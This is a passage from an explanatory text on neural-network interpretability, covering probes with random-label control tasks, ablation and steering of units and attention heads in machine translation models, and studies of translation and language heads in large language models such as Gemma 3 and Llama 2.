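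Hewitt and Liang ran the experiment on ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags for English words. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got most of its score by memorising. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically (as "car" depends on "sees"), the same type of probe did slightly better with random answers than with real ones. The most popular way to restrain such probes is dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it didn't reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

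Powerful probes may also make distinctions that the network doesn't make. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe separately detected that the word ends like a plural and that it is a name, then combined the two itself. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

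Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers, as it did with linear probes on ELMo and on a version that processes the words with an untrained layer of random weights.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe predicts parts of speech most accurately from the first layer, and its accuracy on the second layer is hardly better than with random weights. However, selectivity is clearly higher for the second layer. This may be because the first layer is closer to the input, so the probe can more easily read word identity there and use it as a shortcut.

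The layer comparison in the 2017 translators has the same weakness. The probe had a hidden layer of 500 units, which is far too many by Hewitt and Liang's results, and the translators' first layer led by only about a point or less in German and French. That lead could easily come from the probe memorising words. This removes most of the evidence that word structure belongs to the lower layer in particular, though it doesn't refute the pyramid. The comparison between translating and copying holds up better. A copying network has to preserve word identity, so memorisation should have helped its probe more, yet that probe scored lower.

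Control tasks assume that the network contributes nothing to the score on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that poses the question to a language model as a prompt. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The random tag depends on which word is present, and networks keep that information, so a high control score may partly reflect information in the network. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

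Even a perfectly selective probe would find unit P in the toy translator, although the translator never uses that unit. To learn whether a real translation network uses the grammar it encodes, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether its translations change.

### Eighteen networks and their shared units

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues first needed a way to choose which units to change. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and copying English. Each of the three networks for a task learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences.

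Each network starts from random weights, so unit 232 in one has no reason to resemble unit 232 in another. But if a property is useful enough, several networks might each devote a unit to it. Bau and colleagues therefore ran the same text through all 18 and measured how closely the activations of every unit in the top encoder layer followed those of every unit in the other networks. Their simplest score for unit i is

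MaxCorr(i) = max |ρ(i,j)|, over all units j in the other networks

where ρ is the correlation. It is 1 if two units rise and fall together, −1 if one falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The sign doesn't matter, since a unit that is high for plurals is as useful as one that is low for them. This ranking needs no grammatical labels, so it can pick out units that nobody thought to look for. One of them is active on numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, and not on numbers elsewhere.

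The units ranked highest affect translation quality more than those ranked lowest. In an English-Spanish network, the researchers set units to zero at every word before running the decoder. Removing the top 10 per cent (50 units) lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 10 per cent lowered it by 2 to 3. The pattern was similar for other languages.

Few of the highest-ranked units had much to do with grammar, though. For three of the top ten, the word's position in the sentence accounted for 77 to 92 per cent of the variation in activation, much like the length units of 2016. For another three, the word's identity accounted for 87 to 96 per cent. A method that looks for shared directions, each made up of many units, was even better at finding what the network depends on. Removing five of those directions lowered the network's score by 15 points, and most of the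 top ones identified specific words. So the network spreads word identity over many units and represents position in only a few.

The networks also contained grammatical units, often fairly high in the ranking. In every network, at least one unit separated the start, inside and outside of noun phrases with at least 64 per cent accuracy, and the best reached 79 per cent. In most networks, one unit marked text inside brackets or quotation marks much better than any other.

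One unit in an English-Arabic translation network tracked tense. It was positive on "recognizes", "recalls" and "commemorate" and negative on "published", "disbursed" and "held". "Held" has no "-ed", so the unit wasn't just responding to that ending. But it was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like "recalls". It was a mediocre tense classifier, with an F1 score of 0.56 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms.

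In the French networks, the units most similar to the tense unit had absolute correlations with it of 0.48 to 0.69. The range was 0.18 to 0.51 in the networks that translated into Chinese, which usually doesn't mark tense on verbs, and 0.03 to 0.33 in those that copied English. We would expect this pattern if an encoder develops a tense unit because the decoder has to choose a tense.

### Setting the tense by hand

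To change the tense of a translation, Bau and colleagues looked for the unit in the English-Spanish network that best predicted the tense of the Spanish verb. They then encoded an English sentence, overwrote that unit's activation at the verb, and let the decoder continue. The new value was

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average on words with the original property and μ₂ its average on words with the desired one. The number β sets how far to go. If the unit averages −0.4 on past verbs and 0.2 on present verbs, then turning past into present with β = −1 gives −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, a typical present-tense value. With β = −2 the result is 0.8, which overshoots. The researchers tried a range of values and counted a success when the Spanish word matched to the English verb had the new tense.

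| Change | New tense | Old tense | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past to present | 820 | 85 | 9 | 311 |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 |

These counts give success rates of 67 and 49 per cent, while the BLEU score fell by about 2 points. The old tense remained in only 7 and 8 per cent of cases. In many of the others, no tensed verb corresponded to the English one. Some of those verbs may have had no tensed counterpart in the unaltered translation either, but changing the unit seems to remove the old tense more reliably than it produces the intended one.

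Unlike P, this unit affects the output, and in the predicted direction. It's harder to say that tense is stored there, because several other units may carry tense as well, and a large enough change to one could outweigh them. Some of the published examples used very large changes. The researchers set the unit to −20 to move the French translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into the present tense, and to −50 to make the equivalent change in Chinese. The output of a standard LSTM cell always lies between −1 and 1, so neither network could produce such a value itself. These examples show that the decoder responds to the unit, but not how much it relies on the unit in ordinary translation.

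Changing grammatical number worked in at most 37 per cent of cases and changing gender in 21 per cent, even with the five most predictive units for each. Adding more units didn't help. Bau and colleagues conjecture that the network distributes these properties over more units than it does tense. MIT CSAIL's *Putting neural networks under the microscope* likewise reports that some properties involve many units and others only one or two. It calls the control experiments preliminary.

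Spanish grammar offers a different explanation for the gender result. A Spanish speaker can put almost any verb into another tense, but most nouns have a fixed gender. To make the translation of "the interested parties" masculine, the network had to replace "partes" with a different noun, "partidos", and it misspelled the adjective. Likewise, "questions" became masculine only when the translation changed from "cuestiones" to "temas". Many nouns have no suitable synonym, so a network with a single unit that encoded only gender could still score badly on this test. Number falls in between. "Partes" has an ordinary singular, "parte", but the article and adjective have to change with it, and the intervention touches only the English noun. The three success rates therefore depend on both how the network stores a property and how freely Spanish allows it to vary, and the experiment can't separate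 the two.

Researchers have since applied probes and their controls to other languages and much larger models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags as a control for part-of-speech probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a similar control to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but to study reasoning rather than grammar. Its probes predict whether an activation from a worked-out solution will help when pasted into a run that answers directly. Activations from early in the solution help more often, so a probe could succeed by learning only their position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better than this control.

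Such results support probing as a method, but they don't establish that a language model has a tense unit that can be set by hand. Bau and colleagues tested only LSTM networks with 500 units per layer and left Transformers for later work. Searching for a single unit may be the wrong approach in a language model, because in the Llama 2 model that Moon and colleagues examined, even the unit that best tracked text length did so only loosely.

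## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

A grammatical relation is a link between two words, such as a verb "sees" and its object "car". Attention heads in a Transformer carry information from one word to another, so they are a more natural place to look for such links than single units. A head could perform a step such as "at a verb, look up the object", and researchers can check this by comparing the head's attention weights with the sentence's grammar.

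In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for the encoders of networks that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. They trained the networks on 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from the WMT news-translation competition, and another English-Russian network on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles.

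To decide which heads deserved a closer look, they estimated how much each one contributed to the words the network chose. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the chosen word and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to what each one added. In every layer, a few heads received far more than the others. When the researchers inspected the weights of those heads, they saw three roles:

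- A positional head puts its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. In practice, this was the word just before or just after the current one.
- A syntactic head puts its largest weight on the word that stands in a particular grammatical relation to the current one, and its accuracy is at least 10 per cent higher than that of a guess from position alone.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

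Each network had one rare-word head. It was in the first layer and contributed much more than any other head there. In the subtitle network, it picked out the rarest word in 66 per cent of sentences and one of the two rarest in 83 per cent, excluding sentences made up entirely of the 500 most common words. A person can state the positional and rare-word rules in a few words, but neither has much to do with grammar.

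### Syntactic heads and the positional baseline

To test for the syntactic role, Voita and colleagues used an automatic parser to identify the grammatical relations in each sentence. The accuracy of a verb-to-object head, for example, is the percentage of verbs with objects for which the head puts its largest weight on the object. The table shows the most accurate head for each relation in the two English-Russian networks.

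| Relation | News: best head | News: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb to subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject to verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb to object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object to verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun to adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective to noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb to adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
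| Adverb to verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The baseline is the accuracy of a rule that ignores the words and always picks the word at the relation's most common distance. English adjectives usually stand right before their nouns, so "look one word back" finds the adjective 72 per cent of the time. A head that finds it 74 per cent of the time may be doing nothing more, and it falls short of the paper's 10 per cent margin over the baseline. The distance from a verb to its object varies much more ("sees cars", "sees the car", "sees the old red car"), and the best fixed distance is right only 41 per cent of the time, so a head that finds the object 78 per cent of the time must be taking the words into account.

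A stricter baseline might explain more of the 78 per cent. The rule "take the next noun after the verb" finds the object in all three of those phrases. It uses parts of speech, which encoders represent, but doesn't require working out each noun's role. It would fail on "She gives the man the car", where the next noun is "man" but the direct object is "car". Voita and colleagues didn't test this kind of rule, so their result excludes a rule based on a fixed distance but not one based on parts of speech.

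The best verb-to-subject head was much more accurate in the subtitle network than in the news network. Voita and colleagues suspect that this is because Russian verbs change with grammatical person. Subjects are in the third person 91 per cent of the time in the news data but only 47 per cent in the subtitles, so a news network could usually choose the right verb form by always writing the third person, without looking for the subject. This fits the finding that the tense units in LSTM translators had weaker counterparts in networks that translated into Chinese. But the subtitle network also had more than twice as much training data, and a comparison of Russian, German and French as target languages gave no clear result.

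### Pruning with learned gates

Attention weights show which words a head attends to, but the network might not depend on the information the head takes from them. Voita and colleagues therefore tried to remove as many heads as possible. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number that is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 keeps the head and a gate of 0 removes it.

Ideally, training would minimise the translation error plus a penalty for every open gate. But the number of open gates only changes in whole steps, and training works by finding out whether a tiny change to a number would help. So they made the gates random. In training, each gate takes a new value between 0 and 1 for every batch of sentences, from a distribution that gives exactly 0 and exactly 1 a real chance of coming up. Training adjusts the distributions to minimise

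L = L(translation) + λ × Σᵢ P(gate i is not 0)

and these probabilities do change smoothly. Almost every gate ended up either practically always open or practically always closed, and a larger λ closed more of them.

Removing 38 of the news network's 48 encoder heads lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle network, which translates much shorter sentences, lost 0.25 BLEU when all but 4 of its encoder heads were removed. Heads with a recognisable role tended to be removed last, and an encoder with 17 heads left still had at least one head for every role. Voita and colleagues concluded that these roles are the most important for translation.

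Unlike in an ordinary ablation, however, the encoder continued to train while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over the work of the lost ones. They froze the decoder so that this work couldn't move there. Some heads did take on new work, and as the number of heads fell, positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. The loss of 0.15 BLEU is therefore the effect of removing 38 heads from an encoder that can reorganise itself, and the original encoder may have relied on them much more. Similarly, the survival of syntactic heads suggests that grammatical relations are worth tracking when the encoder can keep only a few heads. Testing whether the original network used its syntactic heads would require switching them off without retraining and counting the grammatical errors. The relevance scores do come from the original network, but they ignore its non-linear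 steps and measure a head's total contribution rather than the contribution of the relation it tracks.

When the researchers pruned heads throughout the news network, including the decoder, they could cut it from 144 heads to 75 without loss. Pruning removed encoder heads first, while the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence were the hardest to remove. With only 26 heads, the pruned network scored 28.9, compared with 29.6 for the full network. A network trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4, so the extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished network can work without them.

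### Fixed patterns instead of learned heads

Encoder heads are so easy to remove that a translation model may never need syntactic ones. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tested this by fixing seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three of them always attend to the current, previous and next word, respectively. The other four spread their weights over more distant words to the left or right, or over the whole sentence with an emphasis on its start or end. For example, at the sixth word of a sentence, the left-context head gives the first four words weights of 1, 8, 27 and 64 per cent. A fixed head can follow a grammatical relation only by coincidence. In a further version, they also fixed the eighth head to attend to the last word.

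| Translation | Sentence pairs | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 |

With one learned head, the losses on German were not statistically significant. They were between 0.2 and 0.6 points with 11.5 million sentence pairs. On the small Vietnamese data set, the fixed patterns improved the translations, presumably because the network didn't have to learn that neighbouring words matter.

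A Transformer of this size can therefore translate about equally well without syntactic heads in its encoder. The networks of 2019 may still have used theirs, since a network can use something it doesn't need. The fixed networks could also have worked out grammar elsewhere, and there are signs that the decoder did some of this. Switching off the one learned head in a trained German-English network lowered its BLEU score by 4.05 points when the decoder had one layer, but by only 0.78 when the decoder had six.

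A wrong verb ending barely changes a BLEU score, so Raganato and colleagues also tested agreement directly. They gave the English-German networks a correct translation and a copy with the wrong verb form, and checked which scored higher. With a six-layer decoder, the fixed patterns did no worse than learned heads, however far the verb was from its subject, even with the learned head switched off. Switching off that head mattered more for words with several meanings, lowering accuracy on one German-English test of word senses from 83.4 to 81.6 per cent.

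A similar experiment that also fixed heads in the decoder had a different result for subject-verb agreement. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced every head that links words within the source sentence or within the translation with a bell curve centred on the current word or one of its neighbours. The curve puts about 40 per cent of the weight on the central word and 24 per cent on each adjacent word. BLEU for English to German fell only from 26.8 to 26.3, but accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 87.5 to 85.8 per cent, and the gap from the original network widened with the distance between subject and verb.

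One would expect this result if heads that choose words by their content help with agreement, since a fixed pattern does worst over long distances. The decoder is also a sensible place for such heads, because a German verb has to agree with the German subject, which the decoder has often already produced. The two experiments suggest that a translation network can use grammar heads in the decoder if it has none in the encoder, although the networks also differed in their training data and attention patterns.

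Parts of the network other than attention heads can also compensate. You et al. removed the blocks of ordinary units from four-layer English-Romanian networks, which lowered the score by 1.8 BLEU with learned heads and 3.2 with fixed ones. The larger drop with fixed heads suggests that the units had taken over some of the heads' work. When the researchers also fixed the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence, the units couldn't compensate, and the English-German score dropped to 21.7.

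### Pronouns and the nouns they stand for

A pronoun's antecedent, the noun it stands for, may be in the previous sentence. The Russian translation of "it" is masculine, feminine or neuter depending on the antecedent's gender, so a model that translates one sentence at a time often lacks the information to choose the right form. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) built an English-Russian Transformer that also takes the previous English sentence as input. All information from that sentence passes through a single attention layer, which makes its flow easier to study.

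Giving the network the previous sentence raised BLEU from 23.9 to 26.1 on subtitles in which "it" referred to a noun in that sentence. The gain was 4.8 points when the Russian pronoun was feminine but only 0.3 when it was masculine, because a network without context tends to guess masculine. The network clearly uses the previous sentence, since it scored 30.14 on the general test set with the real one, 29.69 with a random one and 29.46 without the extra encoder.

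To test whether the translation model's attention picks the antecedent of "it", Voita and colleagues had people mark the antecedent in examples where the previous sentence had more than one noun. The word with the largest attention weight was correct in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the last noun and 77 per cent for a program designed to resolve pronouns. As with the syntactic heads, the result has to be judged against the baseline. In the full test set, where many of the previous sentences had only one noun, the attention agreed with the program in 69 per cent of cases, while the last-noun rule agreed with it in 72 per cent.

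The paper concludes that the network resolves pronouns. That is plausible, but the weights are averages over all the heads in the layer, so they don't identify a pronoun head. The researchers also didn't test whether moving the attention from one noun to another changes the gender of the Russian pronoun. Earlier layers have already mixed information between the words of the previous sentence, so the gender could reach the pronoun through a different word.

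### Forcing a head to look at the antecedent

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed the attention of one head at a time. They used two existing translation models, the English-German OPUS-MT and the multilingual NLLB-200, which they first trained further on multi-sentence passages. In the German test, the model assigns probabilities to three translations that differ only in a pronoun, and it passes if it gives the correct one the highest probability.

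The intervention sets a head's weight from the pronoun to the antecedent at 0.01 or 0.99 and scales the other weights so that the total is still 1. Suppose a head gives the antecedent a weight of 0.60 and two other words weights of 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering the first weight to 0.01 raises the others to about 0.74 and 0.25, while raising it to 0.99 leaves them with less than 0.01 each. If accuracy drops at 0.01, the network normally relies on this head to attend to the antecedent. If accuracy rises at 0.99, the network would do better if the head attended to the antecedent more consistently.

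One head in the decoder of OPUS-MT passed both tests. The unaltered network chose the right pronoun in 78 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on how much context it received. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the head's weight was set to 0.01 and rose by more than 5 when it was set to 0.99. This head links the German pronoun to the German noun, not to the English one, which makes grammatical sense because the English sentence alone doesn't determine the pronoun. "Car" can be translated as "Auto", which is neuter and takes "es", or "Wagen", which is masculine and takes "er".

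This is better evidence for a grammatical rule than any of the accuracies from 2019, because changing the link changed the output in the predicted direction. The rule would be "find the noun that the pronoun stands for and use its gender". But even with the link almost cut, the network chose correctly in well over half of the cases, compared with a third for guessing, so it must also use other information. The researchers also supplied the position of the antecedent themselves, so their experiment shows that attention to the antecedent matters, but not how the head finds it.

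Many heads that attend to the right words did not matter individually. In NLLB-200, several encoder heads linked the English pronoun to its antecedent during translation into French, but changing them had no effect on accuracy. Forcing some heads that normally don't attend to the antecedent to do so improved accuracy.

Two years later, the same group extended the method to language models prompted to translate. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied four models with 1 to 9 billion weights, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. The largest has 1,344 heads. Testing ten possible links between words for each head would take 13,440 runs, or 5,824 hours on a graphics processor. To save time, they computed a gradient for each link, which estimates how much a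 slightly larger weight would reduce the error

L = max(0, P(best wrong word) − P(right word))

This error is zero whenever the model already ranks the right word higher, so only its mistakes count. They then ran the actual intervention on the 3 per cent of links with the most promising gradients. Computing the gradients and running these interventions took 175 hours. They chose the 3 per cent cut-off after running every intervention on smaller models and checking where the helpful links ranked.

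The smaller of two EuroLLM models chose the right German pronoun in 83.1 per cent of cases. Forcing one attention link to 0.99 raised its accuracy by up to 3.6 points. Training the model instead to strengthen four such links, one at a time, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points and lowered BLEU by about half a point at most.

These heads have a causal effect, in that changing their attention changes the choice of pronoun. However, raising an attention weight only shows what a head could contribute, because a model may benefit from a link that it doesn't normally use. Testing whether the model relies on a head requires lowering the weight. Maka and colleagues did this for two heads that normally attend strongly to the relevant words, and found no significant change in accuracy at any weight between 0.01 and 0.99. They suspect that other heads with the same links compensate, which could be tested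 by lowering the weights of all these heads together.

Across all the links in the smaller EuroLLM model, the correlation between a head's average attention and the effect of forcing that attention to 0.99 was 0.05. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a network's output, and Maka and colleagues count the unresponsive heads as evidence that they do not. The same doubt applies to the syntactic heads reported in 2019, because their accuracies measure only which words the heads attend to.

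Some of the heads that do respond aren't specific to pronouns. One head in the smaller EuroLLM model improved results for several kinds of link and several target languages, on tasks that included choosing a pronoun's gender and supplying a verb that English leaves out, as in "I did". A researcher who had tested this head only on pronouns would have described its role too narrowly.

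## Translation inside large language models

Unlike a dedicated English-German translator, which translates any text it receives, a large language model has to infer from the prompt that the user wants a translation, and into which language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry this information.

The researchers split translation into two subtasks, writing in the target language and preserving the meaning of the source sentence. They studied eleven openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 27 billion weights. Their most detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B, which they tested in 20 directions, from English into ten other languages and back.

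### Two ways to spoil a prompt

In the English-to-French task, the model receives five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a sixth English sentence. The prompt doesn't mention translation or French, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The researchers then spoil the examples in one of two ways and leave the sixth sentence unchanged. The sentences in this table are invented.

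| Prompt | Answer to "The dog is asleep" | Answer to "I like tea" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Le chien dort | J'aime le thé |
| Wrong languages | El perro duerme (Spanish) | Eu gosto de chá (Portuguese) |
| Wrong meanings | La gare est fermée ("The station is closed") | Il pleut ce matin ("It's raining this morning") |

In the "wrong languages" prompt, every answer is a correct translation, but the examples no longer show which language should come next. In the "wrong meanings" prompt, every answer is in French but is unrelated to the English sentence.

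Activation patching then restores the missing information one head at a time. The researchers run the model on a spoilt prompt, replace a single head's activation with its average over many clean prompts, and let the later layers continue as usual. The head's score is

Δ = log p(y | spoilt prompt, head at its clean average) − log p(y | spoilt prompt)

where y is the correct next token. If patching a head raises the probability of y from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. If the head doesn't carry the missing information, Δ is close to 0.

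With a one-word answer, it's obvious where to measure this. A sentence has many positions, and at most of them the spoiled examples may make little difference. After "Le chien", for instance, a model will probably continue in French whatever languages the examples were in. Lasnier and colleagues therefore feed the model the correct translation token by token, once after the clean prompt and once after the spoilt one. At each position they compare the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

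D = Σ P(w) × log (P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. D is 0 if the two sets agree. They patch at the position where D is largest.

The choice of position did not matter much. For English to French in Gemma 3 4B, patching at the first token gave the same top two language heads, and even a random position gave similar ones. The choice made a clear difference to the later experiments only in the smaller models.

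### Language heads and translation heads

In Gemma 3 12B, only 5 to 10 heads, under 1 per cent of the total by the paper's count, had a much larger Δ than the rest. They were largely the same heads in all 20 directions. The paper uses "language heads" for those that help after the wrong-languages prompt and "translation heads" for those that help after the wrong-meanings prompt.

To compare the two groups, the researchers took the top 5 per cent of heads for each subtask and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index was 0.13, the same as for two sets of 100 heads that share 23 (23/177). Two random sets of 5 per cent of the heads would share about 5 in 100, for an index of 0.03. The sets are mostly separate, as the paper claims, but they overlap several times more than they would by chance.

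In the next experiment, the researchers steered the model. They gave it an English sentence in a question-and-answer format, with no examples or instruction. At every token it wrote, they added the average outputs that the selected heads produce after clean prompts. When they used about 1 per cent of each kind of head, Gemma 3 12B translated at least as well as it did when told to translate. It scored 34.9 BLEU on translation from English, compared with 37.5 for prompts with five examples. The 37.5 also includes translation into English, which is usually easier, so the real gap may be smaller.

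Steering with only one kind of head gave much worse scores. With translation heads alone, the model conveyed the meaning of five sample sentences correctly, but wrote two in Chinese and one in Spanish instead of French. With language heads alone, it answered two of the five with "Vrai" ("True"), a reasonable French reply to a quiz question, and translated the other three into French. Steering towards French alone sometimes made the model translate, so the two functions are less separate in practice than the averages suggest.

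Lasnier and colleagues also switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, this time with an explicit instruction to translate. As a control, they switched off equally many randomly chosen heads. Losing 1 per cent of the selected heads did far more damage than losing random ones, but the type of damage depended on the direction:

- From English, losing the language heads was worse. The model mixed languages within a sentence, as in "les émissions de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP".
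- Into English, losing the translation heads was worse. The model kept writing English whichever heads it lost, probably because English dominated its training data and is its default.

When the model translated from English, losing the translation heads caused a more gradual decline. The model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly. In one example, it reduced two sentences about the scientific method to a single French one about understanding the world around us. But it translated a long sentence about carbon dioxide emissions in full, so it doesn't always need these heads.

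The average outputs of the translation heads also transfer between translation directions. For example, translation-head outputs from a different language pair, combined with language-head outputs for French, worked about as well as those from English-French. The researchers compared the top translation head's outputs across directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Most similarities were between 0.7 and 0.9. The top language head's outputs were highly similar only when the target language was the same or, in a few cases, closely related, as with Spanish and Portuguese.

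Wolof, a West African language with little training text, was the main exception. Patching had smaller effects for translation to or from Wolof, and the similarities were about 0.3 lower. In the Qwen models, which write Swahili poorly, hardly any head stood out for English-to-Swahili translation.

### Switching translation on or carrying it out

A person could state the rule for these heads as "find out from the examples which language to write, and keep the meaning". This describes the task but doesn't explain how the model finds the French for "blockade".

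The design of the experiment makes it unlikely that these heads would reveal this. The patched activation is an average over clean prompts that contain different sentences, so anything specific to one sentence mostly cancels out. Steering adds the same numbers for every sentence and every word, so they can't contain the translation of any particular sentence. Yet with them the model translated a test set of about a thousand sentences per direction. The rest of the network must therefore already be able to translate, and the added numbers trigger that ability. The weak results for Wolof fit this reading, because the added numbers can't trigger an ability that the model lacks.

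The ablations are the best evidence that the heads do more than signal the model to translate. A model that had lost only that signal should not translate at all, and often it did repeat the source. But it also produced French translations with parts missing, which might happen if the heads helped to transfer the content. Setting a head to zero removes both the constant part of its output and the part that depends on the sentence, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would hold the translation heads at their clean average while the model follows an instruction to translate. If the translations stayed good, only the constant part would matter.

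I think these heads mostly switch the task on, but the signal has to stay on throughout, because the model drifts out of French mid-sentence without the language heads.

Other heads seem to find the source words to translate. According to Lasnier and colleagues, *Token alignment heads* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that link each word of the translation to its source word. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, none of these heads were among the language or translation heads, as one would expect if representing the task and finding the next word are separate jobs.

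*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an attention head that matches words across languages, in layer 7 of a 40-layer language model. When a text repeated the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the matching word in the earlier language, even when the word order differed. It also copied repeated sequences of random tokens, so its rule seems to be broader than translation, roughly "find the matching place earlier in the text and continue from there". The head didn't always raise the probability of the correct word directly, but it helped overall.

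Averaging attention can hide the heads that align translated words with their source words. When *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the attention of a German-English language model over all 32 layers, nearly every English word appeared to attend to the same German word, "in". Scoring each head separately works better. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system for translating live speech that uses Liu and colleagues' score, the share of words for which a head's largest weight is on the correct source word. The system uses the eight best heads for each language pair to decide whether it's safe to output a drafted word. In a diagnostic test, 81 per cent of the attention still went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, so even these heads align words clearly only if one ignores most of their attention weight.

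### Word translation in Llama 2

Before the sentence-level work, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied how models translate single words, mainly in Llama 2 7B. A typical prompt gives an English word such as "cloud" and asks for its Chinese translation. The corrupted prompt replaces the name of the target language with "Nothing".

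They patch in the opposite direction, inserting one head's activation from the spoilt prompt into a run on the clean prompt and measuring how much the score of the right word falls. Their variant, path patching, also keeps other components at their clean values to isolate the head's influence along a chosen path through the network. Fewer than 5 per cent of heads changed the score by more than 1 per cent. Switching those heads off sharply reduced accuracy on English-Chinese words, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than about 2 per cent.

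Zhang and colleagues sort the important heads into three types. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, indicator heads attend to language names and punctuation, and positional heads attend mainly to neighbouring tokens. These roles resemble those that Voita and colleagues found in dedicated translation models, though attending to a colon requires little grammatical knowledge.

Lasnier and colleagues examined the same model and found that four of the top five heads from the word study were language heads. This makes sense because replacing "Chinese" with "Nothing" removes the information that language heads supply. But the most important head in the word study, in the last layer, had a Δ close to 0 in the sentence study. This head may help produce the particular Chinese word, in which case averaging its activation over many sentences would hide its contribution.

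Zhang and colleagues also retrained only the selected heads, about 4 per cent of the model's weights. This raised the BLEU score for English to German from 13.0 to 27.6, almost the same as retraining the whole model (27.9). Retraining an equal number of random weights raised it to 22.7, so selecting the heads helped, but about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on it.

Neither study found heads reserved for one language. The language heads are largely the same for French and Chinese, and only their output differs. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, looked for reserved heads in Aya-23 8B, hoping that users could delete those for languages they don't need. He switched off 384 heads, one at a time, across twelve late layers and had the model answer the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only the English answers and others only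 the Hindi ones.

This is compatible with the other results, because the task was answering questions about a passage rather than translating. The evidence is also weaker. With so many heads and only 500 questions per language, a few heads would appear to matter for just one language by chance, and switching off some heads corrected mistakes instead of causing them. Naufil adds that some heads that had no effect may be backups that only matter when others are missing.

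### Whether the middle layers use English

If the heads only signal the task and fetch source words, something else has to turn "fleur" into "花", the Chinese for "flower". The model might first represent the idea of a flower in a form that doesn't belong to any language, as at the top of the old translation pyramid, or it might translate everything into English first.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. Like the older translators, a language model scores each word by comparing its activations h after the last layer with the word's fixed list of numbers u(w),

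score(w) = Σⱼ u(w,j) × h(j)

and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations of earlier layers, to find out which word the model would write if it stopped there.

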